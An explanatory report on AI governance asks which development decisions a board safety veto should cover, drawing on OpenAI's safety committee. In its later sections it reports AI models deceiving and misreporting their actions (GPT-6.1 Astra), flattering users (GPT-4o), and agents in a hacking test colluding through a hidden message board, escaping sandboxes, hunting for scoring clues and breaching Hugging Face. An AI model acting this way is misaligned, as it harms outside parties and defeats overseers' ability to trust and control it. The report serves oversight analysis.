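# Which AI development decisions a safety veto should cover

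## How a frontier model is made, and where someone could say no

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models write text and code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer without a person guiding each step. Building one takes many months and several stages, and between stages someone inside the company decides whether to continue.

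A decision point is a moment when a developer chooses whether to take the next step with a model. A safety veto is the power of a body outside management to stop or delay a decision on safety grounds. The body has to be outside management because a chief executive who cancels a launch is running the company, and can also overrule a safety team that reports to them. A regulator can hold a safety veto, and so can a board safety committee, a group of company directors who oversee safety. OpenAI has such a committee, the Safety and Security Committee. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. But release comes late in the making of a model, and the decisions before and after it also carry risks.

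### From the budget to the weights

The first decision is how much to spend on computing. Training a frontier model uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the company must build or rent that capacity long before it knows what the model will be able to do. Executives and research leaders draw up the budget. The board usually approves the largest commitments, such as a data centre or a long contract for chips, but it may approve computing capacity in general, with little discussion of the particular models that will use it.

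Pretraining comes next. It is the first and usually the largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Training software repeatedly adjusts the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that its predictions gradually improve. Research leaders choose the size of the model and the data, and they usually decide when to start. The result is a base model, which has broad abilities but is not yet fit for most practical uses. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026), a paper on carrying out the whole process at supercomputing centres, describes what follows as an iterative sequence: preparing datasets, fine-tuning, alignment (training the model towards the behaviour its makers intend), safety validation and optimising for release. Teams may repeat a step several times, and an outsider can find it hard to tell where one step ends and another begins.

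Throughout training, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that the company can test as it would test a finished one. At each checkpoint, the company can continue training, go back to an earlier copy or stop. Engineers and the research leads above them usually make that choice, mostly on technical grounds such as whether the model is still improving.

After pretraining, the company trains the model with reinforcement learning (RL). In an RL run, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a faulty program, and the training software rewards success. Research teams choose the tasks, the tools the model may use and the length of the run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, it said, this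 documentation would be a safety case, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework for them. The post is therefore better evidence of where OpenAI thinks a decision point should be than of any established practice.

During and after training, evaluation teams test the model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers. They compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stated safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whatever the company plans to do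 with it. The teams also decide which computers to run the tests on, what connections those computers have to the outside world, and whether to switch off the model's usual refusals.

Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that made it, where nobody outside the company sees it. Managers generally decide which employees get the model and which systems it can access. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI divides its process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. In the research stage, its policy is to train frontier models with no live internet access. Once employees have a model for practical work, they can give it wider access to the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*,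 a Chinese news summary of the same post.

External release makes the model available to people outside the company. The developer can offer it as a hosted service, which customers reach over the internet while the weights stay on machines the developer controls, or publish the weights. Top executives usually make this decision. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's committee oversees the decision. Releases have also become harder to count. OpenAI noted in April 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. The committee's remit covers "major" releases, so someone has to decide which releases are major.

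After release, the developer may sell fine-tuning access, which lets customers train the model further on their own data. Product managers typically decide whether to offer it, to whom, and with what checks. Customers then choose the data, and one model can become many variants that nobody at the developer has examined individually.

The company may also give the weights themselves to a business partner or release them to the public. Executives negotiate the transfer or decide to publish, and the company's rules determine whether the board votes on it. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run and alter the model.

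A real project is less orderly than this sequence. Testing runs alongside training, and employees may be using one version of a model while researchers train the next. Outsiders know more about the steps than about who decides on them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of AI developers. One company described its governance as planning, then evaluating and mitigating, then deciding, with senior decision-makers taking part throughout. The company scored 25 percent for reporting on its governance structure because it gave too little detail on which bodies were involved.

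### What a board is, and how it learns things

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. In its yearly index of boards in the S&P 500 (a list of large American public companies), the executive search firm Spencer Stuart (2025) describes the board's job as overseeing and advising management, guiding long-term strategy, planning for the chief executive's succession and overseeing risk. Directors do not run the company day to day, and most serve part-time. The average board in the index has 10.7 members, of whom 9.2 are independent under stock exchange rules. Independent directors sit on an average of 2.1 public company boards.

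These boards met 7.1 times on average in 2025, or about once every seven weeks, down from 7.7 times the year before and 8.1 in 2015. Almost a third met five times or fewer. Alphabet, Google's parent company, held six board meetings and Meta held twelve. In Korn Ferry's *Meeting Less, Talking More?*, the corporate governance scholar Charles Elson gives a rule of thumb of five meetings a year, with one each quarter to review earnings and one for strategy alone. Boards add meetings for events such as an investigation or a large merger.

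Those figures describe full boards at listed companies, most of which are not involved in frontier AI. A committee can meet more often than the full board, and audit committees in the index averaged 8.1 meetings. A safety committee could also meet at a day's notice if its rules allowed. But few large companies have much experience with similar committees. Only 11 percent of the boards have a separate risk committee, and Spencer Stuart found none in communication services, the sector in which it places Alphabet and Meta.

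Even if directors met more often, they would still need to know what to put on the agenda. They do not run evaluations or read training logs, so they rely on what others tell them. OpenAI has said that its board's committee gets regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models and has contact with representatives of the safety and security teams, and that the full board gets periodic briefings. All of this information comes from OpenAI's own staff. In its November 2026 post, OpenAI added that its determinations at each stage "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, which leaves open how many of them receive that review or oversight.

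A committee can miss a decision even when nobody hides anything. An engineer who resumes a training run after fixing a fault will probably think of it as maintenance. A manager who gives forty more colleagues access to a new model will think of it as a staffing matter. Even when a question reaches the directors, someone else has already chosen which tests to run, which results to put in the summary and how much time to leave before the planned date.

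Outside evaluators could also inform a committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work with some of the material its own researchers use, including checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. Goodfire will analyse models during training runs, and METR's assessments focus on OpenAI's largest RL run. OpenAI grants access according to what each evaluation needs. Directors with a veto would benefit from the findings only if they received them before making their decision.

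### Observable and reversible decisions

A decision is observable if the board learns of it before it takes effect, with enough evidence to judge it. For example, a teacher might send parents a permission form a week before a school trip, listing the destination, the transport and the number of adults. Parents could not judge the trip beforehand if the form arrived after the bus had left, or if it gave only the date.

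A decision is reversible if the people who made it can later undo most of its effects with a bearable amount of money and effort. Painting a bedroom dark green is reversible because it can be repainted in a weekend, but felling an old oak is not, because planting a sapling would not replace it. How much must be undone and how much money and effort is bearable are matters of degree, so directors and executives may well draw the line in different places.

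Directors can use a veto only on decisions they can observe. They need the veto less when the company can easily undo a step, because they lose less by letting it go ahead and correcting it afterwards, provided somebody notices the problem in time.

A company that cancels a training run cannot recover the money it has spent on electricity and weeks of chip time. But it can calculate in advance the most it could lose, and it can use the chips for other work. The larger difficulty may be psychological, because executives who have spent a fortune on a model have a strong motive to find it safe enough to sell.

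Knowledge is harder to contain than a model. If a training run shows that a new method produces a far more capable model, the company can delete the model, but its researchers will still know that the method works, and some of them will eventually take jobs elsewhere. Similarly, if a model has explained to a user how to exploit a software flaw, the user still has that explanation after the model is withdrawn.

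Model weights are computer files, and copying them costs very little compared with training the model. As long as every copy is on machines the developer controls, the developer can delete them all or shut off access. If a partner company has a copy, the developer can require by contract that the partner delete it, but then has to trust the partner or inspect. Once the weights are public, the developer can neither recall the copies nor find out how many there are. How much of a release the developer can reverse therefore depends on whether it offers the model as a hosted service or publishes the weights.

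### Five questions for each decision point

The same questions apply to every decision point, from the budget to the transfer of weights.

1. What does the company decide, and who decides it? A choice that the chief executive makes twice a year is easier to bring before a committee than one that engineers make every few days.
2. Does the board learn of the decision beforehand? The answer depends on whether a rule obliges someone to notify the directors or whether management uses its discretion.
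3. What evidence exists by then? Before pretraining there are only forecasts of what the model will be able to do. Before a release there should be test results, though they may be incomplete or hurried.
4. What can the company undo afterwards? Money, knowledge and copies need separate answers, since a single step can be harmless in one respect and permanent in another.
5. What does a refusal cost? Chips may stand idle, revenue may come later and a competitor may move ahead. A refusal can also have a price in safety: directors who forbid a risky test will not find out what the test would have revealed about the model.

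## External release: OpenAI's board safety committee

Since October 2025, agreements with two state attorneys general have protected the power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to delay a release. The committee did not exist in 2022, when OpenAI's board reportedly learned of two releases only after they happened.

### Two releases the board missed

In late 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. The two companies had set up a joint safety board to approve new models before either company released them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had run the test without the board's approval and had used a version of GPT-4. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023. Microsoft first denied that the test involved any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that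 an early version of GPT-4 had supplied some of the results and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand. According to *The Optimist*, a 2025 book by the journalist Keach Hagey, one of OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test from an employee, after an OpenAI board meeting at which management had not mentioned it.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview. The underlying model belonged to a series that developers could already use, so people inside the company could think of the launch as a new interface for existing technology.

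Both accounts come largely from people who had fallen out with OpenAI's management. Toner had voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and Kokotajlo had resigned over safety. The India account is better supported because of Microsoft's acknowledgement. If the accounts are right, a veto alone would not have helped, and a duty to notify the directors might not have been enough either. Microsoft ran its release as a limited test and OpenAI treated ChatGPT as a preview, so a manager told to report every major release could honestly have left out both.

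### From advice to a power of delay

OpenAI put the board's power over releases in writing in December 2023, a month after the directors dismissed Altman and he returned. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023), the new guidelines let the board hold back a model even if the company's leadership had judged it safe. The guidelines dealt with extreme risks from the most powerful systems. The power belonged to the whole board, which had not yet formed a safety committee.

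In May 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee, which at first could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI had recently begun training its next frontier model, and it gave the committee 90 days to review the company's processes. The committee had four directors, including Altman, the chief executive, and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and of preparedness (the team that assesses severe risks). Because Altman and his subordinates were members, the committee was not independent of management, and its decisions would not have amounted to a safety veto even if it had been given stronger powers.

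That September, after the review, OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent board oversight committee. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman left and that the committee gained authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches until the company had addressed safety concerns. Tech Monitor quoted a company statement that leadership would brief the committee on evaluations for major releases, and that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board".

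Those words do not specify whether the full board could overrule a delay, or who decides that a concern has been resolved. If the committee decides, it can turn a delay into a refusal by remaining unsatisfied, but if management decides, the committee can only postpone the release.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

The committee's power gained a firmer legal basis when OpenAI reorganised its business. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which controlled a profit-making subsidiary. In 2025 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, asked for commitments in return for not objecting.

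The fullest text on the committee is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. It places the committee in the nonprofit and bars its chair from the company's board. The chair may attend every meeting of that board and its committees, and must receive whatever its members receive on safety and security. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of shareholders. A director therefore may not oppose a delay on the ground that it would cost investors money, although that motive may be hard to prove.

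The scope of the committee's authority depends on two clauses. One covers its oversight of safety and security processes and practices "with respect to model development and deployment". This clause requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. The other confirms that the committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and can go as far as stopping a model's release, even if the release would be allowed under the company's own risk thresholds.

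The committee's power to halt is mentioned only for releases, while its oversight extends to development. On a broad reading of its approval right, the committee could also withhold approval for starting a training run with inadequate monitoring, because that is an action relating to safety in model development. On a narrow reading, the committee approves the company's general safety practices, and a release is the only single event it can stop. The memorandum somewhat supports the narrow reading, because it describes the approval right as consistent with practice before the reorganisation, and the practice OpenAI had described publicly was delaying launches.

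The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) likewise describes oversight of development and deployment in one sentence and a power to halt releases in the next. It also calls the committee a "critical decision maker on safety and security issues".

The contract might settle whether the committee's veto extends beyond releases, but OpenAI has not published it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates who opposed the reorganisation, asked OpenAI to disclose the relevant language and the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority. The report found that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the scope of "safety and security". Until it does, outsiders can be confident only that the veto covers releases.

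Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed authorities the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). They also gave an outside party, California's attorney general, an interest in preserving those authorities. The nonprofit must warn the attorney general before making any material change to them. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court would hear disputes. However, the approval right itself rests on a contract between the nonprofit and the company, and nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. If the company ignored the contract, most of the people who could complain on the nonprofit's behalf would also be responsible for the company's conduct.

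### How often the committee has used its power

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He answered under oath in May 2026, when he testified at the trial of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought over the company's departure from its nonprofit origins. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which delayed the release. He said the committee had met no pushback.

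This testimony is the best evidence that the veto works. The committee's chair gave it in court and described the committee using its power on more than one model. The testimony also suggests that the committee may influence releases more often by asking questions than by formally using its veto. When the committee asks for another test, the company has a reason to run it before the launch date, because the committee can refuse the release.

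But Kolter's account left out which models were involved, how long the delays lasted and what the company changed. A delay could have been two days to finish a report or two months to rebuild a safeguard. The lack of pushback could mean that management respected the committee, or that the committee asked only for what management was willing to give. A count of delays also does not show how many releases the committee should have stopped but didn't.

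Limited resources also weaken the committee. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has dedicated staff to support its oversight of the company. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants and run general operations, but had not appointed a chief executive. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

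The committee may have staff who have not been publicly disclosed, and the report's signatories are critics of the company. One of them, Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, had told the Associated Press the year before that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. The California memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, so the directors could correct a shortage of staff.

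The committee did gain expertise in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment also reduced the overlap between the boards, since Kolter had been the only director who served only on the nonprofit's board. The Delaware commitment to have at least two such directors within a year now appears to be met. California's version calls for a "current" director to take that position, and it is unclear whether that includes a new arrival.

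### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. The model was to follow GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the cancellation on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

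Explaining the decision to the *Journal*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people intend. It was more deceptive and did not always report its actions accurately, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It also had trouble with what OpenAI calls scope authorization. It continued tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

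These faults would matter a great deal in a product meant to do complex work without human help. A user who delegates a task relies on the model's own report of what it did, and a false report could hide an unauthorised action. The model had also improved in some ways; the Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain mentioning "model laziness" and saying the company sets an "extremely high bar" for anything it ships to users. The press accounts give the direction of these changes but no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether GPT-6 Astra, which remained on sale, had passed comfortably.

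The published accounts describe concerns that researchers raised during internal testing and a decision by the company, but none mentions the Safety and Security Committee. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, thezvi, Altman described the decision on CNBC as the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. The committee may have received a briefing, asked a question or requested the delay, but there is no evidence that it did. The case therefore shows that OpenAI's management can stop a launch for safety reasons, but it does not count as a use of the board's veto.

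The case of GPT-6.1 Astra helps show what a safety veto should cover. OpenAI's capability thresholds measure dangerous abilities, not dishonesty about completed work, so a model could have this fault and still stay below every threshold. If management had wanted to launch Astra despite the fault, the committee would have needed its power to halt a release that the thresholds permit.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will look for the root cause and build future GPT-6 models from the same base model, using reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. OpenAI therefore kept most of what it had paid for, so refusing a release at this stage costs less than losing a whole model. But the cancellation did not by itself prevent employees from using GPT-6.1 Astra or researchers from training it further.

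### Taking a hosted model back

If a committee lets a bad release through, the developer can still withdraw a hosted model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update, released on 25 April, made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions within days and on 28 April began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

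Technically, this was close to a complete reversal, because the old version was still on OpenAI's servers and users had nothing to install. The company had also noticed the problem quickly, helped by public complaints about obviously absurd replies. A fault that appeared only in rare conversations, or that users enjoyed, might have lasted much longer.

OpenAI's later account of the episode is less reassuring about the checks before release. The update had done well in automated evaluations, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch specifically measured sycophancy, and it released the update. The update was also one of a series of adjustments to an existing product, so a committee that reviews major releases might never have seen it.

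Withdrawing a model can become harder as people come to depend on it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Some missed the older model's manner, and others had built their work around it. The case shows that although a developer can switch off a hosted model in an afternoon, resistance from users grows the longer the model has been available. It does not show that OpenAI would reverse a withdrawal made for safety, because the company had removed GPT-4o for commercial reasons.

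Switching off a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. Software it wrote may still be running in a customer's systems, along with any flaws. Other developers may have trained their own models on its answers, which passes on some of its abilities without a copy of its weights. Models that act on a computer can have other lasting effects. Engadget reported that OpenAI found more than 50 instances of its agents posting images from ChatGPT users on photo-sharing sites. The company can stop the agents and ask the sites to delete the images, but it can't recall copies that strangers have saved.

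Some harms are permanent. In 2025 the parents of a California teenager sued OpenAI for wrongful death after their son, who had talked at length with ChatGPT, killed himself. Their claim is an allegation, and suicide seldom has a simple cause. But if a model did contribute to a death, changing the model afterwards could protect other people but could not undo that death.

A developer can therefore withdraw access to a hosted release but can only partly undo its consequences. How much that matters depends on how bad the worst early consequence could be. A few days of flattery may be acceptable as a way to learn about a fault, but a few days in which anyone can get help with a serious cyberattack may not be. For a model with that ability, a decision before launch is far more valuable than a quick withdrawal.

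### Why a veto might stop at release

There is a good practical case for giving a board committee a veto over external release only. A release has a date, and management prepares announcements, prices and customer contracts weeks ahead, so it can put a board review on the same schedule. The 2022 episodes show that the definition of a release must include limited tests and previews. With that definition, a launch that skipped the committee would be easy to recognise, because the public would be using the model.

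By then, directors can also examine a finished model. They can read test results for the version customers will get and review its safeguards. Researchers found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, by testing the trained model and comparing it with its predecessor. A committee reviewing the training plan would not have had that comparison.

The committee's limited capacity is another reason to restrict its veto to launches. Part-time directors with little or no staff could study several launches a year in some depth. If they also had to approve training runs, test designs and changes in employees' access, they would probably either hold up work they did not understand or approve whatever management proposed. Approving everything would be worse than having no veto, because management could then cite the board's approval. A veto over launches also has some effect on earlier work, because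 teams that expect the committee to ask for certain evidence before launch have a reason to start collecting it during training.

This case weakens as releases become more frequent. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra. Even a committee that met at short notice would have little time between monthly launches to commission an independent test and read the result. OpenAI can also change a finished model later, as it did when it updated GPT-4o.

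The more serious problem is that a model can do harm before its release. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal evaluation, when there was no launch for the committee to halt. Mowshowitz argues for many veto points on training, use and release. He would give some to the board and some to members of the technical staff, so that the power does not rest with one layer of management.

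The committee's newest member has described a danger that a release veto would largely miss. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote of a meaningful risk that AI capabilities could accelerate so fast that people irreversibly lose control of them, perhaps very soon. He fears this could happen through the automation of AI research, as better models do more of the work of building still better ones. He forecasts full automation anywhere from several months to several years away, but calls this extremely uncertain. A company could run that whole process on its own computers without offering any of the models to customers.

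A veto over release therefore works well against dangers that arise when outsiders get hold of a model, such as a criminal using it to attack a hospital's network. It protects much less against a model that acts without authorisation during a test, or one that speeds up research inside the company.

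## Testing an unreleased model: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also a commercial product. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that only a small number of OpenAI staff used. In an update to its first public statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release the prototype, so a committee with a veto over releases would never have reviewed it.

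### A hacking test with reduced safeguards

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and use flaws in software. OpenAI left out the filters that its products use to block hacking requests, so that it could measure the models' full ability.

It ran many copies of the models as agents, each working alone on a task. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection. But the sandboxes shared one service, an internal store from which agents could download software packages. The agents came to use this store to communicate with each other and to get out of their sandboxes.

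The design of the test seems to have made an escape more likely. According to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the test included 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the others.

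### From the first messages to the attack

The trouble started in training, two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent that could not find a file left a note in the package store asking other agents for it. More agents found the notes and added their own, although OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart. By 26 May agents had reached the internet. Some had created pages on Hugging Face using login credentials that strangers had left exposed online, though OpenAI has found no link between this and the July attack. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the internet access, but training continued.

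On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual network activity. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the package store as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Agents had taken administrator control of the store the day before, and they kept it for more than a week.

Late on 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. The next day responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they knew about and rebuilt the service. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

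Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again through another flaw, which nobody had known about, and set up a new message board. OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine its records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly looking for clues to how the test was scored, so that they could pass tasks they could not solve. OpenAI launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of these joined in too.

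Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company did not yet know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had reported it to law enforcement.

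OpenAI also did not know that its agents were involved when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI staff to agents that had gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack, told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym from running. It announced its involvement on 21 July and later paused some of its training.

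Much of the damage was repairable. Hugging Face could replace the stolen credentials, and it said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. But agents had copied private data and put some of it in public places, and neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI can be sure of recovering every copy. It was also partly luck that the target was Hugging Face. Fortune, in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), raised the possibility of a similar attack on a bank or a hospital, where a few days of disruption could do irreparable harm.

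### Who made the decisions

On-call staff, who handle alerts as they arrive, decided to leave the evaluation running on 27 June. OpenAI has not said why, or whether they consulted anyone more senior. They may have thought that a hacking test was bound to set off security alerts.

OpenAI has not named the people who approved the restart on 7 July. It said the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the message board, or of what the agents' communication meant, when they handled the crash. But on-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. A board of directors had little chance of receiving information that had not reached the company's own incident response leaders. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting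 it, which suggests that the old rules were unclear on this.

One decision did reach OpenAI's executives. Months before the attack, two employees emailed them to warn that the company was not properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, according to a *New York Times* investigation reprinted as DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw messages. OpenAI replied that it takes security concerns seriously. It has separately acknowledged that its software for monitoring models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations in this incident, although it already covered many training runs and most internal coding work.

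Employees also told the *Times* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved. But soon after the attack, critics including Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, had presumed that the choices behind the test reached Altman. Branch's main argument does not depend on Altman's involvement. He called the result a failure of governance as well as of technology because OpenAI chose the test's conditions, its goals and which safeguards to leave out.

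The decision to run these tests without monitoring would have been the easiest for directors to discover. It applied to many tests and lasted for months, and employees had objected to it in writing. A director who asked whether the company monitored its hacking tests should have received a plain answer. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier escapes. The committee's first publicly documented role came after the attack, when OpenAI said the committee was overseeing the review and receiving regular briefings on the new controls.

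Almost all the evidence about who decided what comes from OpenAI. Wijk and his colleagues did not examine the company's investigation or the incidents during training. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report contains none of the employees' reasoning. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the staff involved on 27 June misjudged the danger or lacked the authority to stop a test that others wanted to finish.

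### How much time a board would have had

Staff first linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June, 14 days before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. A board that meets quarterly meets about every 91 days. If the attack was equally likely to begin at any point in that cycle, the chance of a scheduled meeting during those 14 days was 14 divided by 91, or about 15 percent. The table applies the same calculation to the other moments when OpenAI could have stopped.

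| Date | What OpenAI did | Who decided | Days before the attack | Chance of a quarterly meeting in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Continued training after agents reached the internet | Not disclosed | 46 | 50% |
| 27 June | Left the evaluation running | On-call staff advised it | 14 | 15% |
| 7 July | Resumed hacking tests after the crash | Not disclosed | 4 | 4% |
| 10 July | Launched more agents | Not disclosed; probably the researchers running the test | 1 | 1% |

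More frequent meetings would have helped only a little. If the committee had met about every seven weeks, the average for an S&P 500 board, the chance of a scheduled meeting during the 14-day period would have risen to 27 percent. A committee can hold an emergency meeting if somebody asks for one, but staff who had just concluded that a test could continue had no reason to ask.

Part-time directors with few known staff also could not vote on every test, because there are too many. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites four people familiar with OpenAI's training, who told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that these produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

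Starting or resuming a test is still a decision point. OpenAI could have stopped at each of the four moments in the table, and stopping at any of the last three would have prevented or at least reduced the harm to Hugging Face. But engineers and researchers make such choices as part of their routine work, even when another company may bear the consequences.

Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed in 2026 that their models had escaped from tests and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge, according to the *Times* investigation. Not For Private Gain attributes the Anthropic and Meta cases to the companies accidentally leaving models outside a sandbox. A careful check before each test might have prevented those cases, but probably not OpenAI's, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws.

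### Standing conditions instead of a vote

One could reply that OpenAI needed better security and faster alarms, and that a vote by directors would have added nothing. On this view, a board should rely on standing conditions, which are rules approved in advance that stop work automatically when breached. For example, a test might end as soon as any agent reached the internet.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in every evaluation and reinforcement learning run that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

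When OpenAI replayed the July records through its improved monitoring, the system raised an alert more than 30 hours before agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. The replay was an easy test because the company had already studied the incident closely. A real case in September is more persuasive. A model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

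Rules like these suit dangers that develop quickly. In July the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling several groups of its machines. Directors could hardly have received a briefing, understood it and voted in that time. They also had no special ability to judge whether a package store was secure.

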